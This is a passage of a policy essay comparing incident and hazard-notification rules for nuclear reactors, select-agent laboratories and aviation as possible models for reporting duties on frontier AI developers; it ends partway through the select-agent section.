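# Mandatory hazard notification in nuclear power, select agent rules and aviation as models for frontier AI

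## What a duty to report a hazard consists of

A notification duty is a legal obligation to tell a named authority about a specified event or condition within a set time. Nuclear power plant operators, airlines, aircraft makers, and laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens all have such duties. Much of what they must report has hurt nobody. For example, a plant may have to report a safety system that would have failed if needed, and a pilot may have to report that two aircraft came too close together.

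Legislators and researchers now look to these industries for rules that could bind the developers of the most capable AI models. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes an incident regime for the United States and models each part on nuclear power, aviation or the life sciences. Ortega chose these sectors because the worst cases in each, as in AI, could kill thousands of people in a short time. That is a good reason to study them, but it does not show that a rule written for a reactor would require an AI company to report the right hazards. That depends on how the rules work in detail.

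In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects civilian reactors. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Agriculture Department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) run the Federal Select Agent Program, which oversees laboratories that hold select agents, the pathogens and toxins that the government lists as potential severe threats to human, animal or plant health. Each laboratory must register and disclose which agents it will handle, who has access to them and how it keeps them safe (*AI Model Registries*, 2024). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes and enforces the safety rules for US civil aviation, while the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and has no regulatory power. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft and approves many aviation companies,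 which then report to it.

### The five parts

A notification duty has five parts: who must report, the trigger (the event, condition or finding that makes a report due), the clock start and deadline, the recipient, and what happens next. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), which studies reporting in nine US industries, instead identifies seven dimensions, including the anonymity of reporters and whether reporting is voluntary. Time is not one of the seven, but it is hard to leave out of a legal duty, since a report that arrives after the emergency is useful only for learning.

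The duty to report should fall on someone likely to know about the hazard. European aviation law places it on individuals by their jobs, such as pilots, maintenance staff and air traffic controllers, and then on their employers. At an AI company, researchers are frequently among the first to notice new capabilities and early warning signs, according to *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024). A duty on the company alone therefore works only if what they notice reaches whoever files the reports. Even a good main channel misses some incidents. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the FAA's records. Most came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed.

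The simplest trigger for a report is a fixed list of events. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) cites the World Health Organization's health rules, under which governments must always report smallpox and novel influenza. Other triggers require judgement, such as whether a fault "significantly" reduced safety, and poorly worded triggers make it easier to avoid reporting. Wei and Heim describe research on US data-breach laws, some of which exempted encrypted data. Because of this exemption, companies did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the decryption key. In states that closed the gap, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

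A reporting deadline means little unless the rule specifies when it starts. It can run from the occurrence, from its discovery or from a formal declaration, and these may be far apart in time. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes a case in which a reactor shuts down abruptly, everything works, and one of the backup cooling systems is not needed. Twenty days later that system fails a routine test, and engineers work out that it would not have run on the day of the shutdown. A deadline that started at the shutdown would have been running for twenty days before anyone knew there was something to report. Starting it at discovery avoids this problem but gives a company a reason not to look hard for hazards.

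Mandatory reports usually go to regulators, because a regulator can act on them. But Wei and Heim find that agencies without the power to punish tend to win more trust from the people who report. They also note that data from US cybersecurity reports is hard to combine because 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements between them, some of which duplicate each other.

The consequences of a report can range from a database entry to an order that changes how a whole industry works. A reactive inspection, which a regulator opens because of a particular event, falls between the two. These consequences affect the other parts of the duty, because people who expect a fine interpret an unclear reporting trigger differently from people who expect help.

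### From a broken pump to an accident

The words for what people report are easy to confuse. Take a backup pump at a nuclear plant, there to cool the reactor if the normal water supply fails. Its story could go three ways:

1. Technicians test the pump and it does not start. The plant has not needed it. The broken pump is a hazard.
2. The normal supply fails and the operators call on the pump. It does not start, but a second pump does, and the reactor core stays cool. This is a precursor, or near miss: an event that did no harm but removed or tested one of the safeguards against harm.
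3. The normal supply fails and neither pump starts. The core overheats and melts. This is an accident.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), which governs safety reporting in civil aviation, defines a hazard as "a situation or an object with the potential to cause death or injury". The definition also covers potential damage to equipment, loss of material, and a reduced ability to perform a prescribed function, and the pump falls under this part of it. Under this definition, something can be a hazard even if no event has occurred.

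The NRC uses probabilities to identify precursors, the events most likely to have led to severe core damage if additional failures had occurred. When something has happened, such as an abrupt shutdown, analysts calculate the conditional probability of core damage given that event and the equipment that was broken. When equipment was merely out of order, they calculate how much the probability of core damage rose during that period. In both cases the threshold for a precursor is usually one in a million, though it can be higher for shutdowns, to exclude uncomplicated ones.

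Suppose, with invented figures, that a plant's chance of core damage is 2 in 100,000 per year with a pump working and 6 in 100,000 without it, and that the pump turns out to have been broken for three months. The added probability is a quarter of 4 in 100,000, or 1 in 100,000, which is ten times the threshold. The failure can therefore count as a precursor as well as a hazard even if nobody needed the pump during those months, because it removed a safeguard. The NRC leaves Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania plant where a reactor partly melted down in 1979, off its list of significant precursors because the core was actually damaged.

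"Incident" is the least consistently used of these terms. Wei and Heim use it for events that did harm and events that could have, so the second story would qualify. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reserves "AI incident" for events or circumstances that lead to harm. It classes a near miss as an "AI hazard", an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. "Hazard" therefore means a dangerous thing or situation in European aviation law and, often, a near miss in the OECD's vocabulary. Aviation avoids part of the problem by using "occurrence" for any safety-related event, from a minor fault to a crash.

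The choice of word matters because a duty to report "incidents" may or may not cover near misses, such as a pump failure at a plant where a second pump prevented an accident. AI reporting laws already exist, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) finds that definitions still differ on whether harm must have occurred, and that AI has no widely adopted system for tracking near misses.

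### Emergency help and learning

A report can bring immediate help in an emergency, or it can let others learn from a small failure before it becomes a large one. The NRC has separate rules for these two purposes, as Travers (2000) explains in *Rulemaking to Modify the Event Reporting Requirements for Power Reactors*, a staff paper for the agency's commissioners. One rule covers significant events in which the agency may have to act at once to protect the public, or needs accurate information quickly because the public is worried. The other provides material for engineering studies, trend analysis and the search for accident precursors.

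An emergency trigger has to be something a tired operator can recognise in the middle of the night. There should be few triggers, or the important call will get lost among the others. The deadline is hours at most. Nobody will know the cause by then, so the initial notice has to be short and may be partly wrong. Even a short notice takes attention away from the plant, and the NRC's *Event Report Guidelines 10 CFR 50.72 and 50.73* caution that reporting should not interfere with safe operation.

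Learning from hazards requires nearly the opposite rules. The triggers should be broad enough to cover a pump that fails a test when there is no emergency, and the deadline should give engineers time to take the pump apart, because a follow-up report written within an hour would contain a guess about the cause. Many systems therefore use both an early notice and a follow-up report, and Wei and Heim think a similar two-stage arrangement may suit severe AI incidents.

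A dispute from 2000 shows that a report can be useful as data even when it has no value as an alarm. Safety equipment at a reactor sometimes starts up on a false signal, which the NRC calls an invalid actuation. Most of those who commented on the proposed rules, chiefly plant operators, wanted to stop reporting these events. As Travers explains, the staff agreed that they did not belong among the urgent telephone reports. But the agency used the data to estimate how reliable the equipment was, so it kept the requirement. Because the events were not urgent, it gave plants weeks to report them and let them make a brief call instead of writing a full report.

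The main reason to collect reports of small failures is that there are so many of them. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. They also cite an estimate that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events. These are medical figures, and nobody knows the ratio for advanced AI. The preamble to the European Union's aviation regulation similarly notes that accidents often follow lesser incidents and deficiencies that reveal a hazard. EASA's *How will Regulation (EU) No 376/2014 contribute to enhance aviation safety?* describes the system the regulation was meant to improve as mainly reactive. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds another reason, treating the reporting of adverse events as a critical first step towards measuring the benefits and costs of regulation.

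The report on the pump that brings help and teaches engineers something may also prove that the plant neglected its maintenance. Wei and Heim's framework has two goals, accountability and learning, and does not list emergency help. They find that few systems pursue both goals, because the prospect of a fine deters the people whose candour the learning depends on. European Union aviation law makes prevention the sole objective of occurrence reporting and excludes blame and liability. A regulator that receives reports of serious failures cannot always set blame and liability aside, and the same conflict between accountability and learning arises when the reports concern AI.

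### When a model is a hazard

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Ortega borrows a British government definition, under which frontier systems match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models. Unlike a reactor, which is still a reactor after better ones are built, a model can drop out of this category without changing, simply because better models appear.

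Training produces weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's permission or safeguards.

Most of the other terms concern how developers decide what is safe enough. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which further action becomes necessary, such as the ability to give a beginner real help in making a biological weapon. A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules for which safeguards each ability requires. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It breaks a broad claim into narrower, testable ones. In an example Ortega uses, the broad claim is that a system poses no unacceptable cyber threat, and one narrower claim is that it cannot help a technically skilled person without security expertise find and exploit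 software flaws in a realistic setting.

In these terms, a model may be a hazard before anything has happened. Suppose that a developer finishes training a model, tests it and finds that it can give the beginner that help. Nobody outside the company has used the model, and there has been no accident or near miss, but the model already has the ability. In Wei and Heim's scheme this is a hazard, a condition of the system itself. It becomes what they call a "situation" once the system comes into contact with the outside world, and may later become a near miss or a harmful event. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) likewise lists evidence of dangerous capabilities as something to report separately from incidents and near misses.

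The broken pump is an imperfect comparison for a model, because the model's danger comes from what it can do rather than from a fault. A select agent in a laboratory freezer is a closer comparison, since the government tracks it because of the harm it could do if it got out. But a laboratory can look up its pathogen on a list, while a developer has to infer what its model can do from tests, and a poor test can miss a dangerous ability.

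A workable duty to report hazards needs a line, such as a capability threshold. Almost anything has the potential to cause harm, so a duty based on that definition alone would cover every model. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which concerns a possible government-led effort to build very powerful AI, recommends a report whenever a model shows any capability on a list fixed in advance. It describes the companies' own safety frameworks as too loosely specified to serve as the basis for such reports. At the time, only the framework from the developer xAI named the tests it would use to track dangerous abilities, and it did not set the scores that would require a response.

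Ortega would instead require developers to report any event that weakens a claim in the safety case. This can reveal problems well before they cause harm. However, the proposal applies only to models that the public can already use, so it would exclude unreleased models, although Ortega accepts that developers could in principle write safety cases for internal use as well. This exclusion matters a good deal for weight theft, because a thief can take the weights before release and no regulator can recall the copy.

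## Reactor event reports and the licensed design they are measured against

Unlike an AI developer, which has to work out from tests what its model can do, the operator of a nuclear plant starts with an approved description of safe operation that staff can use to recognise departures. Most of this description is in two documents. The safety analysis report describes the plant's design and gives calculations of how the plant would respond to a set of assumed accidents, such as a broken cooling pipe. The technical specifications, which are part of the operating licence, set limits on temperatures and pressures, list the equipment that must work and state how long the reactor may run without it. For example, if one of two emergency cooling pumps breaks, the operator commonly has 72 hours to repair it before having to begin shutting down the reactor.

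Most of the events a plant must report urgently are departures from these documents. The main rule is 10 CFR 50.72, which means section 50.72 in Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The government's online edition of the code (the eCFR) gives the text in force in July 2026 under the heading *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*. Operators must telephone the NRC's Operations Center in Rockville, Maryland, which is staffed day and night, within one hour of declaring an emergency. For nonemergency events, the deadline is one, four or eight hours, and operators must report only those that occurred in the three years before their discovery.

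### Declared emergencies

Each plant has an emergency plan with four classes of emergency. From the least to the most serious, they are:

- **Unusual event:** the plant's level of safety may be falling, or there is a security threat.
- **Alert:** safety has fallen substantially, or may do so.
- **Site area emergency:** functions that protect the public have failed in a major way, or probably will.
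- **General emergency:** serious damage to the reactor core is happening or about to happen, and radioactive material may escape from the building around it.

The plan ties each class to conditions that staff can check, such as a radiation reading or the loss of all alternating-current power for 15 minutes. A shift manager can therefore compare instrument readings with a table instead of judging the severity from scratch.

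When the company declares an emergency, staff must first notify state or local agencies and then immediately call the NRC, no later than one hour after the declaration. A manager could delay the call by delaying the declaration, so a separate emergency planning rule requires plants to be able to declare an emergency within 15 minutes of the instruments showing that emergency conditions exist.

For an alert or anything worse, the plant must also switch on the Emergency Response Data System within an hour. This automatic link sends readings from the plant's computers to the NRC, so the agency can follow the state of the reactor without relying entirely on reports from a busy control room. If the dedicated telephone system is out of order, staff must use an ordinary telephone or any other method that works.

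### Breaking the licence to protect the public

The only nonemergency event with a one-hour reporting deadline is a departure from the licence under section 50.54(x). That section lets operators depart from the licence in an emergency if they must act at once to protect the public and can see no adequate way of doing so within its terms. A licensed senior operator has to approve the decision. For example, if the only quick way to get water to the core is to open a valve that the technical specifications require to stay shut, the operators may open it. They then have one hour to report what they did, unless the NRC has already heard about the situation through an emergency declaration.

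Operators file the report instead of seeking permission, because they have no time to seek it. They rarely do this. The NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for the Proposed Rule*, a cost study for a plan to cut the reporting requirements, puts the average at 0.005 such reports per reactor per year between 2000 and 2022. Across the roughly 94 reactors in the United States, that is about one report every two years.

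### The four-hour and eight-hour lists

The company must report four kinds of event within four hours. The first is the start of a shutdown that the technical specifications require, as when the 72 hours run out and the pump is still broken. The second is a trip, the sudden shutdown of a running reactor by its protection system. The third is emergency cooling water entering the reactor in response to a genuine signal, or failing to enter when it should have. Planned tests are excluded. The fourth is any event affecting health, safety or the environment about which the company plans a news release or notifies another government agency.

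The eight-hour list is longer:

- serious degradation of the plant or its main safety barriers
- an "unanalyzed condition" that significantly degrades safety
- the start-up of certain safety systems on a genuine signal, for example when the outside power supply fails and the emergency diesel generators start
- a condition that could have prevented a safety function
- the transport of a radioactively contaminated person to an outside hospital for treatment
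- a major loss of the plant's ability to assess an emergency, respond to it off the site or communicate about it.

The NRC's *Elimination of Immediate Notification Requirements for Nonemergency Events* (2021) restates the reasoning behind the deadlines, which reflect what the agency may have to do next. The NRC wants some reports within four hours because the public may already be worried or the agency may need to start monitoring the plant. It allows eight hours for events that might require action within about a day, such as sending inspectors.

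Most of these triggers are yes-or-no questions that someone in the control room can answer, such as whether the reactor tripped or the diesels started. Nobody has to estimate how close the plant came to an accident, and the NRC's precursor analysts do that sort of calculation later. A news release or a contaminated patient need not involve any fault in the reactor, and these are on the list largely because the agency expects questions about them.

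### Triggers that need judgement

Two of the eight-hour triggers can apply when nothing has happened at all, and they are much harder to use.

An unanalysed condition is one that the plant's safety calculations do not cover. The NRC's reporting guidelines give the example of gas in cooling pipes that the calculations assume are full of water. If an engineer finds large pockets of gas, the calculations no longer show that the plant would get through an accident, even if every pump and valve works. Gas is reportable if enough accumulates that it could hinder the removal of heat from the core, but small pockets are not, because earlier analysis has shown them to be harmless. This reporting trigger makes sense only because so much analysis already exists, since every condition would qualify at a machine that nobody had analysed.

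Even at a reactor, the word "unanalyzed" would cover many trivial conditions if the rule did not also require that safety be significantly degraded. But one comment to the NRC complained that the words "seriously", "significantly" and "could" lead to strenuous debates within companies and with the agency. Another comment estimated that each company does 30 to 40 evaluations a year that end with a decision not to report. In April 2024 the agency published draft guidance to clarify when a plant is in a degraded or unanalyzed condition.

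The other difficult trigger is a condition that, when discovered, "could have prevented" a safety function. The rule lists four: shutting the reactor down and keeping it safely shut down, removing leftover heat, controlling the release of radioactive material, and limiting the consequences of an accident. The cause can be broken equipment, a wrong procedure or a design error that an engineer finds on paper.

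A plant does not have to call the NRC about one broken component if a backup in the same system was available and could have done the job. If the backup pump in the earlier example fails a test but the second pump works, the plant does not have to call. If both pumps contain the same faulty part and neither would have run, the plant must call within eight hours, even if nobody has needed either pump. The exemption spares the NRC a call about every failed part, but it also means the agency cannot rely on the calls to spot pumps that are slowly wearing out across the country.

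After a plant makes its first call, staff must immediately report any worsening during the event, any change of emergency class, the results of new assessments and whether their countermeasures are working. They must also report "information related to plant behavior that is not understood". At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators cut back the emergency cooling water because an instrument reading led them to think the system held too much, but water was escaping through a valve that had stuck open. Operators in that position cannot correctly explain the problem, but they may be able to report that the readings do not make sense together.

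The duty to report puzzling behaviour is unusually broad because it has no severity threshold, but it applies only to an event that the plant is already reporting. If a reactor behaves oddly and no other trigger applies, the rule does not require a call.

### The written report

Section 50.73 requires a written licensee event report within 60 days of discovery. The report must describe what happened, the cause of each failure if known, the safety consequences, the corrective measures and any similar past events. Its triggers overlap with the telephone list but also cover other events, including operation that the technical specifications prohibit. A pump that lay broken for three months would therefore normally require a written report even if its backup worked throughout. The triggers also include past conditions that could have prevented a safety function but that staff corrected before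 anyone recognised the problem.

Three of the events that require a telephone report do not in themselves require a written one: a news release or notice to another agency, a contaminated patient, and a loss of emergency capabilities. The call may be the only report of these events that the public sees.

Companies that run reactors find the written reports far more useful than the telephone notices, which several of them told the NRC contain too little information to act on. They learn about problems at other plants mainly from written event reports, NRC publications and a database kept by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body. Two private citizens wanted the written reports to be due within 30 days. The NRC replied that a shorter deadline might leave it with less information about root causes.

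### Defects that a supplier finds

A plant can test only its own pumps, but the manufacturer may have sold the same model to twenty plants and may learn of a fault from its factory records before any of them does. Part 21 of the same title of the code therefore applies to companies that supply safety-related parts and services as well as to those that run the plants.

The baseline here is the purchase document, and a deviation is a departure from the technical requirements the buyer wrote into it, such as a shaft made of the wrong steel. The supplier generally has 60 days from discovery to evaluate whether the deviation could create a substantial safety hazard, and must send the NRC an interim report if it needs longer. A supplier that cannot judge this, perhaps because it does not know where the part sits in the plant, has five working days to inform its customers so that they can. Once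 a director or responsible officer receives information of a reportable defect, the company has two days to notify the NRC and 30 days to follow up in writing. A director or officer who knowingly fails to notify the NRC can face a civil penalty.

The two-day deadline starts only after the evaluation, so more than two months can lawfully pass between the discovery of the wrong steel and the first notice of a defect. The 50.72 deadlines are much shorter, partly because an operator can usually see at once that a reactor has tripped, while a supplier may need to study how each customer uses a part.

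### Two calls from Pilgrim

In January 2015, winter storm Juno cut off the Pilgrim Nuclear Power Station in Massachusetts from its outside electricity supply, and the reactor tripped. The plant notified the NRC, which entered the report in its public log as number 50769.

Trips are fairly routine, and the average reactor reported about one every two years between 2000 and 2022. But about ten hours after its first report, Pilgrim made a second report, number 50771. There had been complications in the plant's response, and systems meant to limit the consequences had failed. Conditions still had not met the criteria for activating the emergency plan, but the NRC's Incident Response Center began monitoring the plant. Both reports appear in the log for 28 January.

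At that point the agency knew that systems had failed, but a telephone notice does not have to explain why. The explanation was due in the written report 60 days after discovery, in late March, about two months too late to monitor anything.

The index to the NRC's *Event Notification Reports for 2025* (2025) shows an entry for nearly every working day. The agency expects 563 responses a year on its notification worksheets, which take 281.5 hours in total, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Renews Nuclear Event Reporting Forms, Business as Usual* (2026). These figures come from an April 2026 Federal Register notice and cover nuclear fuel plants, users of radioactive materials, and research and other non-power reactors as well as power reactors. For power reactors alone, the NRC's cost study estimates 2.3 nonemergency notifications per reactor per year, using data from 2017 to 2022. That would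 be a little over 200 a year nationwide.

Filling in a worksheet takes half an hour, but most of the work comes earlier, when engineers are deciding whether they have something to report.

### From Three Mile Island to the cuts of 2000

The accident at Three Mile Island began at about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, and the NRC's regional office learned of it at 7:45. Eleven months later the agency issued the first version of 50.72, which required plants to report twelve types of significant event within one hour. These events included an uncontrolled release of radioactivity and the plant being in an uncontrolled condition.

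The one-hour deadline proved too demanding for much of what plants had to report. In 1983 the NRC separated emergencies from other events and set up the system of written reports. It made smaller changes in 1992. The 2000 revision set the present deadlines of one, four and eight hours and extended the deadline for written reports from 30 to 60 days. In that revision, NRC staff kept the reports of false start-up signals as a source of reliability data.

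The same revision narrowed which departures from the baseline a plant had to report. Until then, a plant had to report any condition "outside the design basis", meaning outside the functions and limits its designers had worked to. This test was clear in principle, but it also covered departures that hardly affected safety. The NRC dropped it and kept the narrower requirement to report unanalysed conditions that significantly degrade safety. The change removed many unimportant reports but left room for disagreement over the word "significantly", which people were still disputing two decades later.

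### The industry's case against the calls

In August 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, petitioned the NRC to abolish all nonemergency telephone reports. It wanted to keep the emergency notices and the written reports.

The NRC stations resident inspectors at the plants, and companies already have procedures for telling them when something happens. The institute mainly argued that a second notice to headquarters served no safety purpose and distracted key staff during the event. The public would still get a fuller account within 60 days. The institute also claimed that in almost 40 years the NRC had never used one of these calls to act within hours to protect the public.

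Of the 16 public comments that followed, 11 supported the petition, all from the institute or reactor companies. Two opposed it, one supported it in part and two were off topic. A nongovernmental organisation wanted to keep the reports of shutdowns, degraded conditions and several other events because the seriousness of these events may not be obvious at first.

In its 2021 reply, the NRC pointed out that companies tell resident inspectors about events voluntarily, with no deadline. If a reactor tripped on a Friday night, the inspector might not hear until Monday. Calls to the Operations Center also reach trained staff and are recorded, while conversations with an inspector are not. If inspectors had to gather the facts and pass them on, the work would merely move from the company to the regulator, at a time when the inspector should be watching the plant.

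The agency partly accepted the complaint about distraction. A company knows whether it is issuing a news release, so reporting one takes little more than a telephone call. Deciding whether a condition is unanalysed can take far longer. But some commenters questioned whether a company without enough people to decide if an event is reportable has enough to deal with the event.

The two sides were partly talking about different things when they argued over whether the calls had ever led to action. The NRC cited its monitoring of Pilgrim and a case at the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, where both reactors tripped in April 2015 and the agency decided within about a day to send a special inspection. It also counted 140 inspections in response to events between 2006 and 2018. These cases show that the NRC uses prompt information, and a report that arrives after 60 days could not have served the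 same purpose. They do not show that the NRC stepped in within hours to protect the public, which was the institute's narrower point, or rule out that a prompt call to the resident inspector would have had the same result. The stronger argument for the rule is that without it nobody would have to make that call promptly.

One piece of evidence suggests that unclear wording causes a good part of the burden. Plants used to send hundreds of reports a year about lost emergency capabilities. In 2014 the NRC endorsed industry guidance that spelled out which losses were reportable, and the number fell to about 50 or 60 a year, even though the reporting trigger stayed the same.

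### Six notifications to drop

The NRC rejected wholesale abolition but agreed to review the triggers one by one. Its commissioners set limits on the review, listed in the project manager's slides (Sieracki, in *50.72 Proposed Rule*). The staff could not make the resident inspectors responsible for gathering and communicating information. The staff also had to stop if the changes did not justify their cost or would unacceptably weaken the agency's awareness of events.

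In November 2022, NRC staff concluded that six of the notifications could be eliminated and that two others needed clearer guidance (NRC, *Reporting Requirements for Nonemergency Events at Nuclear Power Plants*, 2022). They also recommended letting companies submit reports by means other than telephone. The table combines these recommendations with the average reporting rates for 2000 to 2022 from the NRC's cost study.

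| Event | Deadline | Reports per reactor per year | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency departure from the technical specifications | 1 hour | 0.005 | Keep |
| Start of a required shutdown | 4 hours | 0.171 | Keep |
| Emergency cooling water enters the reactor, or should have | 4 hours | 0.045 | Drop |
| Trip of a running reactor | 4 hours | 0.466 | Keep |
| News release or notice to another agency | 4 hours | 0.527 | Drop |
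| Seriously degraded plant or safety barrier | 8 hours | 0.138 | Keep, with clearer guidance |
| Unanalysed condition | 8 hours | 0.262 | Keep, with clearer guidance |
| Start-up of a safety system on a genuine signal | 8 hours | 0.478 | Drop |
| Condition that could have prevented a safety function | 8 hours | 0.743 | Drop |
| Contaminated person taken to an outside hospital | 8 hours | 0.032 | Drop |
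| Major loss of emergency capabilities | 8 hours | 0.778 | Drop |

On these averages, the six notifications make up about 70% of the total. The staff argued for dropping them because the events are unimportant to safety, need no prompt action or reach the agency by another route. The last reason partly holds even for a condition that could have prevented a safety function. A plant that finds both its emergency pumps broken will often have to start shutting down soon afterwards, and it must report the start of the shutdown within four hours. But if mechanics repair one of the pumps quickly, the NRC might have no formal notice until the written report. The NRC could therefore still have learned from such events under the plan, but the information would have been less useful as a warning.

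The savings would have been small. The NRC's cost study estimates that the industry would have saved a net total of about $4 million in operating costs, in 2023 dollars, over the remaining life of every reactor in the country, or roughly $2,800 per reactor per year. The NRC would have saved slightly more than the industry. The industry total implies about eight hours of company time for each report, but the study's table lists 100 hours, which would make the savings about twelve times as large.

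Even $2,800 may be too high. The study assumes that each reactor would avoid 2.6 reports a year, based on averages going back to 2000, but its more recent data show only 2.3 nonemergency reports per reactor per year, including those that would remain. The saving would also disappear in any state that wanted the reports for itself. The study assumes this would happen in Connecticut, which has one operating plant.

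This weakens the claim that the calls are a heavy burden, but it does not show that the six triggers are worth keeping, since a report that nobody uses is wasteful even if it takes little effort. The study also omits the 30 to 40 evaluations a year that end without a report, which may well be a greater burden than the reports. Dropping a trigger would remove its evaluations too, but two of the triggers that cause the most argument, the degraded and unanalysed conditions, would have stayed.

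### The proposal of September 2026

The staff had planned to finish this rule in February 2026. Instead, the subject became part of a much larger rewrite of nuclear regulation under Executive Order 14300, which directs the NRC to speed up reactor licensing. On 11 September 2026 the agency proposed a package of changes under docket NRC-2025-1138. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (Hale, 2026) lists the package's main elements, including updated requirements for reporting nonemergency events, clearer and updated rules for reporting defects, and less routine reporting and record-keeping. The package also covers subjects such as earthquake design, control-room staffing and companies' financial qualifications.

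Hale's outline does not list the notifications that would be eliminated. The 2022 list shows which ones the NRC's staff then thought could be dropped, but it comes from the earlier rulemaking and may differ from the new proposal. The NRC's chairman, Ho K. Nieh, defended the package as a way to replace outdated requirements with "smarter, risk-informed approaches" while keeping strong safety margins. The public had 30 days from publication in the Federal Register to comment.

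A week after the proposal, a letter on the website of the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) questioned whether the agency had properly evaluated the combined effect of its changes on safety, security and public confidence. According to the letter, there were 27 rulemakings affecting 47 regulations, along with 71 guidance documents. The letter supports efficient regulation and its most specific concern is radiation limits, but its general point applies to event reports. The earlier plan relied on other NRC processes to catch what licensees would no longer report by phone. If the agency is changing those processes at the same time, it cannot assume they will still do so.

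The agency's February 2026 plan scheduled the final rule for publication on 23 November, but it also scheduled the proposal for May, four months before it appeared. On 22 October the NRC completed the first major change to its reactor regulations under the executive order, a separate rule on the use of test data from government demonstration reactors (*NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test* (2026)). The reporting changes were still only a proposal on that date, so plants still had to make every call on the existing list.

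## Select agent reports and the loss of a listed material

A laboratory's reporting duties are based on a government list of dangerous organisms and toxins and the laboratory's own inventory of the ones it holds. These records are simpler than a reactor's safety analysis report, which describes how the whole plant should behave. If a vial on the inventory is missing from the freezer, the laboratory has to report it.

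The rules for agents that threaten people are in Part 73 of Title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins* gives the text in force in August 2026. The Agriculture Department has parallel rules for plant diseases (7 CFR 331) and animal diseases (9 CFR 121).

### What the list covers

The list names organisms and toxins such as Ebolavirus, the plague bacterium and ricin. The health secretary must review it at least every two years, considering how badly each agent harms people, how contagious it is and whether drugs or vaccines work against it. The agents with the greatest potential for deliberate misuse, including anthrax and smallpox, are classed as Tier 1 and need extra security.

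The list also covers genetically modified versions of these agents and genetic material that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus. A laboratory can ask the government to exclude a weakened strain, but the strain falls under the rules again if anyone restores its virulence.

For toxins, whether most of the rules apply also depends on the amount held. A researcher can hold up to 1 milligram of botulinum neurotoxin, or 1,000 milligrams of ricin, without being subject to them. CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024), a proposal to revise the regulations, explains that the Department of Homeland Security modelled attacks in which people inhaled or swallowed each toxin. On that basis, CDC proposed raising the limit for conotoxins, which come from sea snail venom, from 100 to 200 milligrams.

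Laboratory staff can therefore usually look up whether a material counts. The weakness is that the rules do not cover dangerous organisms missing from the list. In 2020 CDC asked whether it should add four hantaviruses, citing their fatality rate. It decided against this because they rarely spread between people and are hard to grow. Two commenters had also warned that listing them would disrupt research. So a laboratory that loses a vial of hantavirus has no duty under these rules to report it.

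### Registration and the inventory

A laboratory must register before it acquires a select agent, unless an exemption applies. The registration certificate covers one physical location, named agents and specified activities, and lasts at most three years. Everyone must pass an FBI records check before getting access. The Federal Select Agent Program had 230 registered organisations and 8,902 approved people at the end of 2024, according to its 2024 annual report.

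Each organisation must appoint a responsible official who has the authority to act for it and must be physically present at the site. The official inspects every registered room each year. If the organisation loses its official, it must tell CDC or APHIS immediately.

Staff with access to select agents must immediately tell the laboratory's responsible official about lost keys, suspicious visitors, missing agents, releases and any sign that someone has altered the inventory. The laboratory must notify the government only of thefts, losses and releases. A lost key could lead to a theft, but the laboratory normally deals with it internally.

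For each agent in long-term storage, the inventory records the strain, the number of containers acquired, their source, the freezer they are in, and who took them out and when. For toxins it also records the current quantity. The laboratory must carry out a complete audit when a collection moves, when the scientist in charge of it arrives or leaves, and after a theft or loss. Because these audits are triggered by events and not held on a fixed schedule, a vial could be missing for some time before anyone counts the collection.

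Counting containers is a less reliable way to detect theft of organisms than of toxins, because a thief can take a drop from a vial and grow more of the organism from it. The number of vials stays the same, much as a model's original weights stay in place when someone copies them.

### Theft, loss and release

Section 73.19 requires a report "upon discovery of the theft or loss" of a select agent. Neither the section nor the definitions in Part 73 explain "theft" or "loss". The programme's annual report describes theft as unauthorised taking and loss as a failure to account for the material. The plant rule, reproduced in FindLaw's *Notification of theft, loss, or release*, and the animal rule, in LegalFix's *Notification of theft, loss, or release*, have the same trigger for theft and loss.

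The regulation is more exact about a release, which is reportable in either of two cases:

- The release causes "occupational exposure", which Part 73 defines as any reasonably anticipated contact through the skin, eyes, mucous membranes, a wound or the air that may result from an employee's work.
- The agent gets outside the "primary barriers of the biocontainment area", such as the ventilated safety cabinet in which a scientist handles it.

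A jab from a contaminated needle is reportable even if the scientist never becomes ill. The plant rule covers only releases outside the primary containment barriers, not worker exposure, presumably because plant diseases don't endanger the people handling them.

A release that infects nobody is a near miss, but a loss is harder to classify because it may be a clerical error or the first sign of an attack, and the laboratory often cannot tell which. The rule therefore requires laboratories to report every theft or loss, even if they have since recovered the material or identified who took it.

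### Immediate notice and Form 3

The laboratory must notify CDC or APHIS immediately by telephone, fax or email. Registered laboratories now report through the programme's online system. For a theft or loss, a laboratory under Part 73 must also notify the appropriate law enforcement agencies. The regulation sets no deadline in hours, unlike the one-, four- and eight-hour deadlines for reactors.

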